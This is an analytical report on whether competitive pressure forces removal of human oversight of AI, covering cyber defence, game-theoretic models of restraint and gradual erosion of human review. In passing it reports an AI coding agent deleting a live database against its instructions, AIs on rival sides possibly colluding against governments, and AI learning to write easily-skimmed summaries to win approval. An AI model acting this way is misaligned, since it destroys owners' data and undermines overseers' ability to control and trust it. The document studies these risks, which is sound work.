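Defenders use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Ticong's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026) reported that by May Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part.

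People do much of that slow part. Anthropic (2026) explains on a public dashboard that outside security firms check Claude's findings and report them privately to the people who maintain the software and issue fixes. Anthropic considers how many reports the maintainers already have before sending more. In November it lowered its count of reported flaws, mainly because many were duplicates.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, which is over thirty a day.

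AI systems can also find and patch software flaws on their own. In the final of a 2025 DARPA contest that barred human help, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68 percent of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 11 of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) puts the average cost at about $152 per task.

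Removing the maintainers might not protect users much sooner. Suppose AI writes a patch in ten minutes, a maintainer approves it the next day, and users take two weeks to install it. Without the maintainer, users would be safe after about fourteen days instead of fifteen. Automatic installation would save much more time, and people could still approve each patch. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the AISI results, the NCSC advised patching within hours and putting fewer systems on the internet. A day's wait for approval would be too long for that target, but the maintainers could meet it by working in shifts.

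### Matching the attacker

The most direct response to an autonomous attacker is an equally autonomous defender. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers to be able to automate every stage of an intrusion soon, and Britain is planning an autonomous defender called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that it would combine "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time. Computer Weekly adds that these agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

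The NCSC also has doubts about relying on such agents now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the views of Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs. An attacker's AI can easily check whether a break-in worked, and the attacker loses little if it fails. A defender's AI works on live systems, often can't check whether it has succeeded, and may cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He adds that some directors would see a botched defence that shuts down a company's computers as no better than an attack.

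This is bad for defenders, but it also weakens premise 4. If a blue agent takes a thousand actions a day and one of them each day wrongly shuts down a service for an hour, the company loses 365 hours of service a year. The company might do better to keep its human defenders and accept an occasional successful attack.

Matching also makes defenders resemble each other. Ghanem warns that AI systems with similar training tend to fail in the same places. Suppose half of a program is easy to write and half is hard. One AI writes it, making a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of the easy parts and 19 percent of the hard parts. Another AI checks it and misses 1 percent of the mistakes in easy parts and 19 percent of those in hard parts. Each fails 10 percent of the time on average, so one might expect mistakes to get past both in 1 percent of parts. The true figure is 1.8 percent, because both struggle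 with the hard half. In general,

*P*(escape) = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where *b* is the chance that the first AI makes a mistake in a given part, *t* is the chance that the second misses it, and the covariance measures how far the two rise together. Using models from different companies helps, but often less than one would hope, since they learn from much of the same public code.

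If defenders automate as fully as attackers, people still set the goal of staying safe but no longer make many of the decisions that affect others, such as which hospital system to disconnect during an attack. Cotra considers heavy dependence on AI defences "extremely precarious". Every country's military would come to rely on them, and if the AIs on both sides had goals of their own, they might cooperate against both governments. Even perfectly obedient AI would give its supplier enormous power. If one company got far enough ahead, the only adequate defence against that company might be its own AI.

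Rivals would also have trouble telling whether such a system was for defence. A red agent that can find a way into its owner's network can probably find one into somebody else's. In the attacks the NCSC described in November, criminals used software made for authorised security tests. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that a state should both remove its own weaknesses and exploit its adversaries', and the same agents could help with both. A blue agent that can only disconnect its owner's computers is much less threatening, but an outsider may not know which kind a country has.

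### Fast defence within limits set beforehand

People can also decide before an attack which actions to allow. Ghanem proposes that a named person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that software may take at machine speed, chosen mostly because they are quick to undo. The software has to wait for approval to take any other action, and if that action can't wait, the software can't take it at all. Stock exchanges do something similar with circuit breakers, as do armed forces with automatic missile defence.

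Ghanem's limits depend on how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the software. The limits can therefore differ greatly between actions in the same company.

| Action | Place of people | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank security alerts | Out of the loop | The ranking changes nothing on the network |
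| Block a source of traffic | On the loop | The block expires automatically |
| Disconnect a working server | On the loop | Staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
| Change code for logins or encryption | In the loop | The reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's reasons |
| Change what the software is meant to do | People decide | AI may draft the change |

An incident in 2025 shows why reversibility matters. An AI coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade any changes. The company avoided a disaster because it could recover the data from a backup.

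With a narrow envelope, people keep most of the decisions that matter, but they can't judge each case, which can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose an intruder is stealing a hospital's records at three in the morning, and the only quick way to stop the theft would also disconnect equipment on a ward. The hospital can forbid the software in advance from doing this, but then it will lose some records even on a night when the ward is empty. An AI that could weigh the two risks might do better. The forcing claim is persuasive only if rules like the hospital's cause losses so large that the defender can't recover.

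An envelope limited to the owner's own network doesn't threaten rivals, but they may still worry that the owner could widen it by changing a setting. They probably couldn't see the change from outside. Ghanem wants every widening recorded, along with who approved it. This helps accountability inside an organisation but doesn't reassure a foreign government that can't read the record.

### Hardening

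Some defences need no reaction because the attack fails. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

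At one line a second, a person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Software can check every step, as it does for mathematical proofs in Lean, so people need to check only that the proofs are about the right thing.

The proofs have serious limits, however. They cover 239 specific ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs don't cover the rest of a company's network, and they can't stop an intruder who has a real password. When AI models broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, Martin reports, most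 used basic means such as exposed login details.

Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, is more hopeful. Its *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that they could replace the race to patch one flaw after another. Even without proofs, good defences can hold for a while. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the most difficult ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol had solved only 17 percent of the hard ones, so a system that is safe now may not stay safe into next year.

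Of the possible responses, hardening best fits Buterin's hopes for a world where defence is easy. Claude may write a proof with no one watching, but people can take weeks to decide what to prove and whether to use the result. A defender can also publish the proof without helping a rival attack. But a state could keep the bugs it finds along the way secret and use them in attacks. A country with very secure networks might also attack others more freely, because it would have less reason to fear retaliation.

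### Deterrence and recovery

Deterrence works through what happens after an attack, so the response doesn't have to be fast. Anthropic took ten days to investigate the spying campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to go through the data. People had time to decide what to do, although they couldn't take back what the spies had already stolen.

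An attacker who cares only about money has no reason to attack if

*q* × *S* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of punishment, *S* is what the punishment would cost and *G* is the gain from the attack after expenses. If a break-in earns €100,000 and the chance of punishment is 1 percent, the punishment has to cost more than €10 million, which is more than most criminals could pay. Cheaper attacks also increase *G*, and the safest criminals live in countries that protect them. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) expects the new UN treaty on cybercrime to have limited reach partly for this reason.

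States have more to lose, so deterrence may work better on them. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably won't change their goals. A government that doesn't attack a power grid because it fears retaliation would presumably still fear it if AI did the hacking, as long as the victim could work out who was responsible.

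Recovery reduces what an attack can achieve. A speaker in *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (2025), an interview from the London School of Economics, points out that most cyberattacks are temporary and reversible. A company that can restore its systems in an hour has less need to stop every intruder within seconds. Restoring systems doesn't help with stolen secrets or physical damage.

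People still make all the important decisions under this approach, including whom to blame and how to respond. Prosecutions, sanctions and backups also look nothing like preparations for an attack, whereas preparing to retaliate by hacking does, because a state has to build the offensive tools beforehand and its rivals can't know that it will use them only in response.

### Reflexes and goals

A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline may arrive too fast for people to stop. But the right first response is nearly always to block or divert it, so the owner can automate that response and keep every other decision. In most of the cyber cases, the forcing claim proves only that defenders need to automate responses like this. It gives them no reason to let AI choose whom to spy on, when to retaliate or what risks to accept.

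The claim is much stronger when an attack is fast, irreversible and new. Nobody can write a rule for an attack they haven't imagined, or prove software safe against a weakness they haven't thought to rule out. Defenders would then need AI that can work out a response by itself, and they might have to let it act before anyone understood why. Cotra's company with a large lead in AI could put everyone else in this position. Even then, removing people would help only if the defenders' AI was nearly as good as the attacker's. If it was far behind, they would have needed to prevent the attacker from gaining that lead.

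The forcing claim also has little bearing on ordinary competition. When one freight broker dismisses its reviewers and cuts its prices, the other nine have no equivalent of blocking an attack or restoring data from a backup. Some might find customers who will pay extra for human review. The rest would have to cut costs elsewhere or dismiss their own reviewers, so premise 4 is more plausible in business than in much of cyber security.

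## Restraint as a game: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and evolutionary stability

If rivals can copy a defector, an actor deciding whether to keep its people has to guess what the others will do. Game theory studies choices like this. We can use it to test the first half of premise 5, that voluntary restraint fails, by working out when an actor that cares only about its own payoff would still keep its people.

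Suppose a market has only two freight brokers, and each either keeps its reviewers (restrained) or dismisses them (autonomous). Each broker gets *R* (reward) if both are restrained and *P* (punishment) if both are autonomous. If only one dismisses its reviewers, that broker gets *T* (temptation) and the other gets *S* (the sucker's payoff).

| A broker's payoff | Rival restrained | Rival autonomous |
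|---|---|---|
| Restrained | *R* | *S* |
| Autonomous | *T* | *P* |

### Three games from four payoffs

Let *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. If the rival keeps its reviewers, a broker gets 4 by dismissing its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival has dismissed its reviewers, the broker gets 1 by dismissing its own and 0 by keeping them. Dismissing them is better in both cases, so both brokers do it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept their reviewers. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each broker gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other broker keeps its own.

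If *T* falls to 2, perhaps because a broker without reviewers loses customers to a rival with reviewers, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If the rival is restrained with probability *p*, a broker's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from autonomy, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. The outcome is stable if both brokers keep their reviewers or if both dismiss them. A broker that would like to keep its reviewers may still dismiss them because it doesn't trust the other to keep its own.

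With *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 0 and *S* = 1, the worst outcome is for both to be autonomous. This might describe two countries whose automated forces could start a war by mistake. The game is chicken, and the best reply to an autonomous rival is to stay restrained. Each country would therefore like to switch first and have the other stay restrained. If neither can move first, in one equilibrium each switches with probability one half, and both end up autonomous a quarter of the time.

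Two comparisons separate these games, provided that both actors prefer joint restraint to joint autonomy (*R* > *P*).

| | Copying a defector pays (*P* > *S*) | Holding out pays (*S* > *P*) |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting first pays (*T* > *R*) | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| Defecting first does not pay (*R* > *T*) | Stag hunt | Restraint always pays |

Premises 1 to 3 are about *T* and *R*. They cover the speed and savings a lone defector gains, minus its losses from errors. Premise 4 is about *P* and *S*. Hardened software, backups and narrow automatic defences all raise *S*, since they help an actor that keeps its people survive a rival that doesn't. If *S* rises above *P*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. Good defences can therefore keep some actors restrained without removing anyone's reason to defect first.

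If *P* is greater than *R*, there is no dilemma, because both brokers would be better off without reviewers. This might happen if the reviewers mostly overruled correct answers. People would then lose control of these decisions because nobody in the market wanted to keep the reviewers, and more trust between the brokers would not change that.

### Level rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Anthony Aguirre, 2026) models which game two states are playing over superintelligence. In the model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the states are that anyone can build superintelligence.

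If a loss of control would be bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be somewhat less bad, they may face a stag hunt, in which each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If the states fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

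Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners can then decide who wins. This is a problem for a balanced augmentation world, which deliberately keeps actors level. Building superintelligence is a different decision from dismissing reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to any contest in which a small gain in speed decides the winner. Being level does not add this pressure where the fastest actor wins only a few more customers.

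### Penalties

A penalty deters defection in the same way as it deters a cyberattack. If someone detects a defection with probability *q* and makes the defector pay *F*, restraint pays against a restrained rival when

*qF* > *T* − *R*

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *T* − *R* is 1. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be more than 4, the defector's entire payoff.

The penalty must also deter a broker whose rival has already defected, which requires *qF* > *P* − *S*. If *P* were 2 instead of 1, an expected penalty of 1.5 would deter the first defection but not a second one in response. The penalty would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the brokers would still need to trust each other.

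A decisive advantage makes *T* much larger. If *T* is 100 and the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to exceed 388. The defector might also become strong enough to ignore whoever imposes penalties, which would bring *q* close to zero. Fines can therefore sustain restraint much more easily among freight brokers than among states competing for military dominance. Fines also depend on someone detecting whether an actor has removed its people, which is a separate practical problem.

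### Can a defector spread?

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species so often fight without seriously hurting each other. Their answer used the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a rare alternative can't displace once nearly everyone follows it. Write *E*(*X*, *Y*) for the payoff to strategy *X* against strategy *Y*. Strategy *I* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *J*, either

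*E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*)

or

*E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*).

This applies whenever successful strategies spread, even if nobody reasons about anyone else. For example, firms may copy whichever competitor is making the most money.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only autonomy is stable. The first broker to switch to autonomous AI earns 4 while the restrained brokers earn about 3, so others copy it. Restraint doesn't spread this way, because a lone restrained broker earns 0 while the autonomous brokers around it earn 1.

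Both restraint and autonomy are stable strategies in the stag hunt. If 10 percent of brokers are autonomous and brokers meet at random, the restrained ones get an average payoff of 2.7 and the autonomous ones 1.9, so the defectors have a reason to rehire their human reviewers. If 60 percent are autonomous, the averages are 1.2 for restrained brokers and 1.4 for autonomous ones, and the restrained brokers start to let their reviewers go. A balance like this can survive a few defections but not a shock that makes most actors switch at once, such as the release of a much better model.

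In chicken, neither restraint nor autonomy is stable alone. Whichever strategy is rarer does better, so with these payoffs the population settles at half restrained and half autonomous. Some actors would keep people in their decisions indefinitely without any agreement or enforcement, but half of the world's decisions would be made without a person.

These results change if restrained actors can choose their partners. Suppose each broker does a share *a* of its business with brokers of its own kind and the rest with brokers chosen at random. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, restraint does better than defection whenever *a* is above one third, however many brokers have already defected. Refusing to deal with a defector is therefore a viable alternative to copying it, as long as brokers can tell who still has reviewers.

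### Ten actors instead of two

As with premise 3, universal restraint becomes less likely as the number of actors grows. If ten actors are each 95 percent likely to remain restrained, independently of the others, all ten will do so only about 60 percent of the time. How much this matters depends on how many defections the restrained actors can survive.

Suppose the stag hunt now has ten brokers, and one defector is enough to reduce every restrained broker's payoff to 0. A broker should keep its reviewers only if it thinks the probability that all nine rivals will keep theirs is above 0.5, which means trusting each rival to do so with probability above 0.926. That threshold was 0.5 with two brokers, and it rises to 0.993 with a hundred.

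But suppose the restrained brokers can withstand one defector. If each of the nine rivals stays restrained with probability 0.95, the chance that at most one defects is 93 percent, compared with a 63 percent chance that none does. Having many rivals is therefore most dangerous when a single defection decides the contest. These figures assume that the rivals choose independently. Real actors watch each other, so one defection may prompt others, and a law that binds everyone may keep them all restrained.

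### Repeated play and the first defection

The two brokers probably compete every month, so each can punish the other later. One way is a grim trigger, under which a broker keeps its reviewers until its rival first defects and then dismisses them for good. A defector gets 4 once and 1 in every later month, while a broker that holds gets 3 every month. If a broker values each month at δ times the one before, restraint pays when

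δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

which is one third here. Almost any real company is patient enough for that, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't doom restraint among rivals who expect to keep meeting.

Punishment fails if the first defection is decisive, because the victim can no longer punish. Suppose a defection has some chance of giving the defector 10 in every later month whatever the rival does, and otherwise the rival punishes as before. For a broker with δ = 0.9, restraint is the better choice only if that chance is below about 21 percent. More patience barely raises this threshold, because a patient broker also values a permanent victory more. Even a broker that cares about the distant future as much as about next month would defect if the chance were above about 22 percent.

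*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that each choose, at every moment, how fast to improve their AI, from 0 to a top speed of 1. The model responds to a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

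The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing together at speed *g*. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let *h* be the constant disaster risk that would make racing as costly as it is in the model. If the companies start level and *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no agreement to pace forever can last. Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what happens is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

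Selfish companies can restrain themselves if the danger to both is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, when the risk is not too high, companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any defection if and only if each company values pacing at least as much as a joint race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies doing safety research move at a fraction *g* of top speed, and a rival sees a company's progress only after a lag of *L*, a defector can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival reacts. With a six-month lag and *g* at one half, the lead is worth three months of development at full speed. The rival never recovers it because neither company can exceed top speed. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, so the companies might gain by committing to show their internal progress to outsiders.

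Restraint in this model depends on the risk of a disaster that would ruin both companies, so the model gives more reason to expect restraint from AI laboratories than from freight brokers, whose mistakes mostly hurt their own customers.

### The layoff trap

The matrices so far simply assume their payoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive them from a market in which firms replace workers with AI and laid-off workers then buy less. There are *N* identical firms with *L* tasks each. Firm *i* automates a share αᵢ of its tasks, and the average share across all firms is ᾱ. The firm's profit is

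πᵢ = Π₀ + *L*(*s*αᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½*k*αᵢ²)

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates, *s* is the wage saved per automated task after paying for the AI, and *k* measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. The term ℓ is the spending the industry loses for each task automated. It equals λ(1 − η)*w*, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

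The firms split total sales equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. Its best choice is to automate a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, whatever the others do. To maximise their combined profit, the firms would have to stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The difference is

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

A monopolist has no such gap, because it bears the whole loss. The gap grows with the number of firms, so here more competition leaves the firms worse off.

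In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30 percent of lost wages. If the wage is €100 per task, *s* is €70 and ℓ is €35. With very many firms, each automates twice the share that is best for them jointly. If *k* is €100, those shares are 70 and 35 percent. With seven firms, each automates 65 percent and gains about €1.60 per task compared with no automation. At 35 percent, each would have gained about €6.10 and laid off fewer people.

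The factor of two holds only when *k* is greater than *s*. If AI becomes very cheap and easy to install, both shares rise to 100 percent and the gap disappears, because even firms acting together would then automate everything.

When *k* is zero, each firm automates either everything or nothing, and the game can be an exact prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two firms, and each task a firm automates saves it €3 but destroys €4 of sales, split equally between them. If both automate, each loses €1 per task. If only one does, it gains €1 per task and the other loses €2.

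An agreement among some of the firms helps only partly. If five of the seven firms in the example cooperate, they automate 45 percent of their tasks, still above the best joint level of 35 percent, while the two outsiders stay at 65 percent and benefit from the others' restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that threats would keep such a group cooperating, because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and a firm that has paid for a new system and laid off its staff won't readily reverse course. They argue this informally because their model has only one period.

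Their remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or €30 with seven firms. Each firm would then bear the full loss it causes and would choose 35 percent. Neither a universal basic income paid from general revenue nor a proportional tax on profits would change a firm's decision about its next task, though the basic income would support living standards. Retraining would shrink the problem by raising η. A government could also demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals can't see, so the argument favors enforceable limits over voluntary ones.

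This argument depends on the lost spending not returning to the industry. The basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. Relaxing either assumption usually narrows the gap without closing it. A more serious objection is that interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed and spent what the owners saved. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions this would remove the case for the tax. They reply that lower rates may not restore the spending when rates are already near zero or when laid-off workers can't borrow. They also acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed at which the effect would show up in profits.

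The model is about jobs and spending, whereas premise 5 is about who makes decisions. A firm could lay off most of its staff and still have a person approve every important action. Freight reviewers also buy very little freight, so ℓ would be close to zero for the ten brokers.

But the same algebra applies to any harm that one firm's defection spreads over its whole industry. Suppose each unreviewed shipment saves a broker €5 but does an average of €8 of damage to customers' trust in all freight brokers. If ten brokers share that damage equally, the defector bears only €0.80 of it and gains €4.20. If all ten defect, each loses €3 per shipment. Whether such damage is large in any real market would have to be measured.

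### When everyone stops checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) directly models people's checks of AI output, which the paper calls verification and this report calls review. Each user either checks the AI's work where it matters or accepts it by default. Accepting it saves the user effort, but everyone suffers as errors spread. Hila therefore orders the payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, but does not estimate them.

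Hila models small groups with a different game, in which everyone does best by matching the others' standard. Colleagues who agree to disclose their use of AI and record their sources therefore have no reason to break the agreement. Hila considers three outcomes plausible across a whole society: most users stop checking, a lasting minority continues to check, or institutions impose standards through audits and penalties.

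The first outcome is a lock-in, in which the value to each user of accepting AI output by default is

*U*(*n*) = *Q*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *n* is the number of people who do it, *Q* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved, and *r* is the benefit a user gets from each additional person who works the same way. Quality eventually falls as *n* grows, because errors build up and people lose the skill to spot them. Suppose *C* is 1, quality drops from 8 to 6, and the benefit of working the same way as others rises from 0 to 4. The value to each user goes from 8 to 10, so people have more reason to accept the output even though it is worse.

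This argument is theoretical, and the numbers only illustrate it. But it shows that review could collapse even if no competitor has a decisive advantage or is trying to win. Hila doesn't treat the collapse as permanent, since users may go back to checking if they notice too many errors.

### Older models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which the first AI is decisive. Each of *n* teams has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

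If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five. This suggests that a world with many comparable and hostile actors would be dangerous, though the result depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first takes the whole prize.

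Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts more corners. The finding that companies can restrain themselves more easily when they see each other's progress applies when rivals have time to respond before the race is over. In the 2013 model, the race happens only once, so a team can use what it learns to compete but not to punish.

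In 2020 The Anh Han and colleagues published an evolutionary model of the AI race, in which developers copy whichever rivals do best. When someone could win the race soon, most developers tended to end up ignoring safety. But developers' interests conflicted with society's only over a middle range of risk. At high risk, developers chose safety anyway. At low risk, society was better off with speed, so rules that required caution in every case could do harm.

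### Where the payoffs come from

A game-theoretic model can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but researchers still have to find out what the payoffs are. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 1,612 recorded AI risks by the games that might describe them. The AI model classified 604 of the risks as involving strategic choices by several actors, and matched each of those to about three games on average. Its instructions encouraged it to include every plausible game, which partly explains the overlap.

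One of the resulting scenarios presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister most wants to build them while the rival accepts limits, and most fears accepting limits while the rival builds them. If the minister instead feared an accidental war between two automated forces more than defeat, the same weapons would create a game of chicken. When two people read 30 finished scenarios and named the game in each, they agreed on 26. The game is fairly clear once each side's preferences are written down, so most disagreement about real cases is probably about what each side wants and what would happen.

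Governments and companies also act on what they believe the payoffs are, so two states in a stag hunt will both defect if each thinks the other sees a prisoner's dilemma. Most of these models allow only two choices, but a real firm can raise the limit on unreviewed payments a little every year. The payoffs change as AI improves, so an actor may have good reason to keep its people this year and none in three years.

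An actor that lets AI run its strategy may also let the AI choose between restraint and defection. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on their scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent, so whether two such actors restrained themselves could depend heavily on which company's model each used.

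## Gradual loss of oversight compared with a deliberate switch

Most models of the instability argument start with a defection, in which one actor deliberately removes people from decisions where the others keep them. Human oversight can also disappear through drift, a gradual weakening without any single decision to end it. For example, a freight broker defects if it dismisses all its reviewers at once, but drifts if it gives each reviewer more shipments every month, doesn't replace those who leave, and stops expecting them to find anything.

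*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many contributing actors and no single defining event. This makes gradual cuts in oversight hard to punish. Suppose each of ten brokers threatens to dismiss its human reviewers if any rival's review rate falls at least 10 percentage points below its own. The threat may well deter a sudden defection. But if all ten start by reviewing every shipment and cut their rates by 5 points every quarter, the rates stay equal and no broker carries out the threat. Human review ends after five years, with each broker still holding a tenth of the market.

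Explaining a gradual loss of oversight takes fewer assumptions than explaining a deliberate switch. The gradual loss can happen even if removing people brings no decisive advantage, as long as each small reduction in review looks slightly cheaper or more convenient. But because it is slow, people have years to reverse it if they notice.

### When did the firm defect?

Suppose a broker reviews every shipment in its first year with AI, half of them in the second year and 1 percent in the third. It is hard to say when the broker defected. If it defected when it first let one shipment through without review, nearly every firm that uses AI is a defector. If it defects only when review reaches zero, a broker could review one shipment a year and still count as restrained. A threshold of 50 percent would separate a firm that reviews 51 percent of its shipments from one that reviews 49 percent, though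 the two hardly differ. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left.

The percentage is also a poor measure of what the reviewers can still do. Suppose the broker handles 1,000 shipments a day and reviews ten at random. If a fault in the AI spoils 5 percent of its offers, the reviewers have a 40 percent chance of seeing a bad one on the first day and a 92 percent chance within five days. But they have only a 1 percent chance of stopping a single disastrous offer. If they instead review the day's ten largest contracts, they may still make most of the decisions that matter.

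*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a matter of degree. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that an actor can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. At 1 percent, the broker has lost control of individual offers but may still control its pricing policy, if it notices when the policy fails and can change it.

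Asking whether the broker could still go back to fuller human review seems more useful than asking when it defected. A broker that reviews 1 percent of shipments but could review them all next month is in a much safer position than one whose last experienced reviewer has retired. A law could still set an arbitrary minimum number of reviews, much as speed limits are arbitrary, but that would not stop reviewers from approving everything.

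### How review becomes a formality

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, connects decades of research on automation to AI agents. One well-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much and accept its suggestions even when they are wrong. Another is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. A tired reviewer may click "approve" even without trusting the AI.

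In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are less prepared to step in when they have to. A freight reviewer who used to price 40 shipments a day by hand would know roughly what a winter crossing should cost. After five years of approving the AI's prices, the same reviewer might not notice one that is far too low.

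Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think agents make this worse, because a reviewer has to follow a long plan while the agent is carrying it out. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when training an AI, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and people will then review even less carefully. The risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

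Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine only returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. All of this takes time, so a firm under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip it. Bastani and Cachon's work on contracts gives another reason to expect oversight to weaken gradually, because paying people to stay attentive becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

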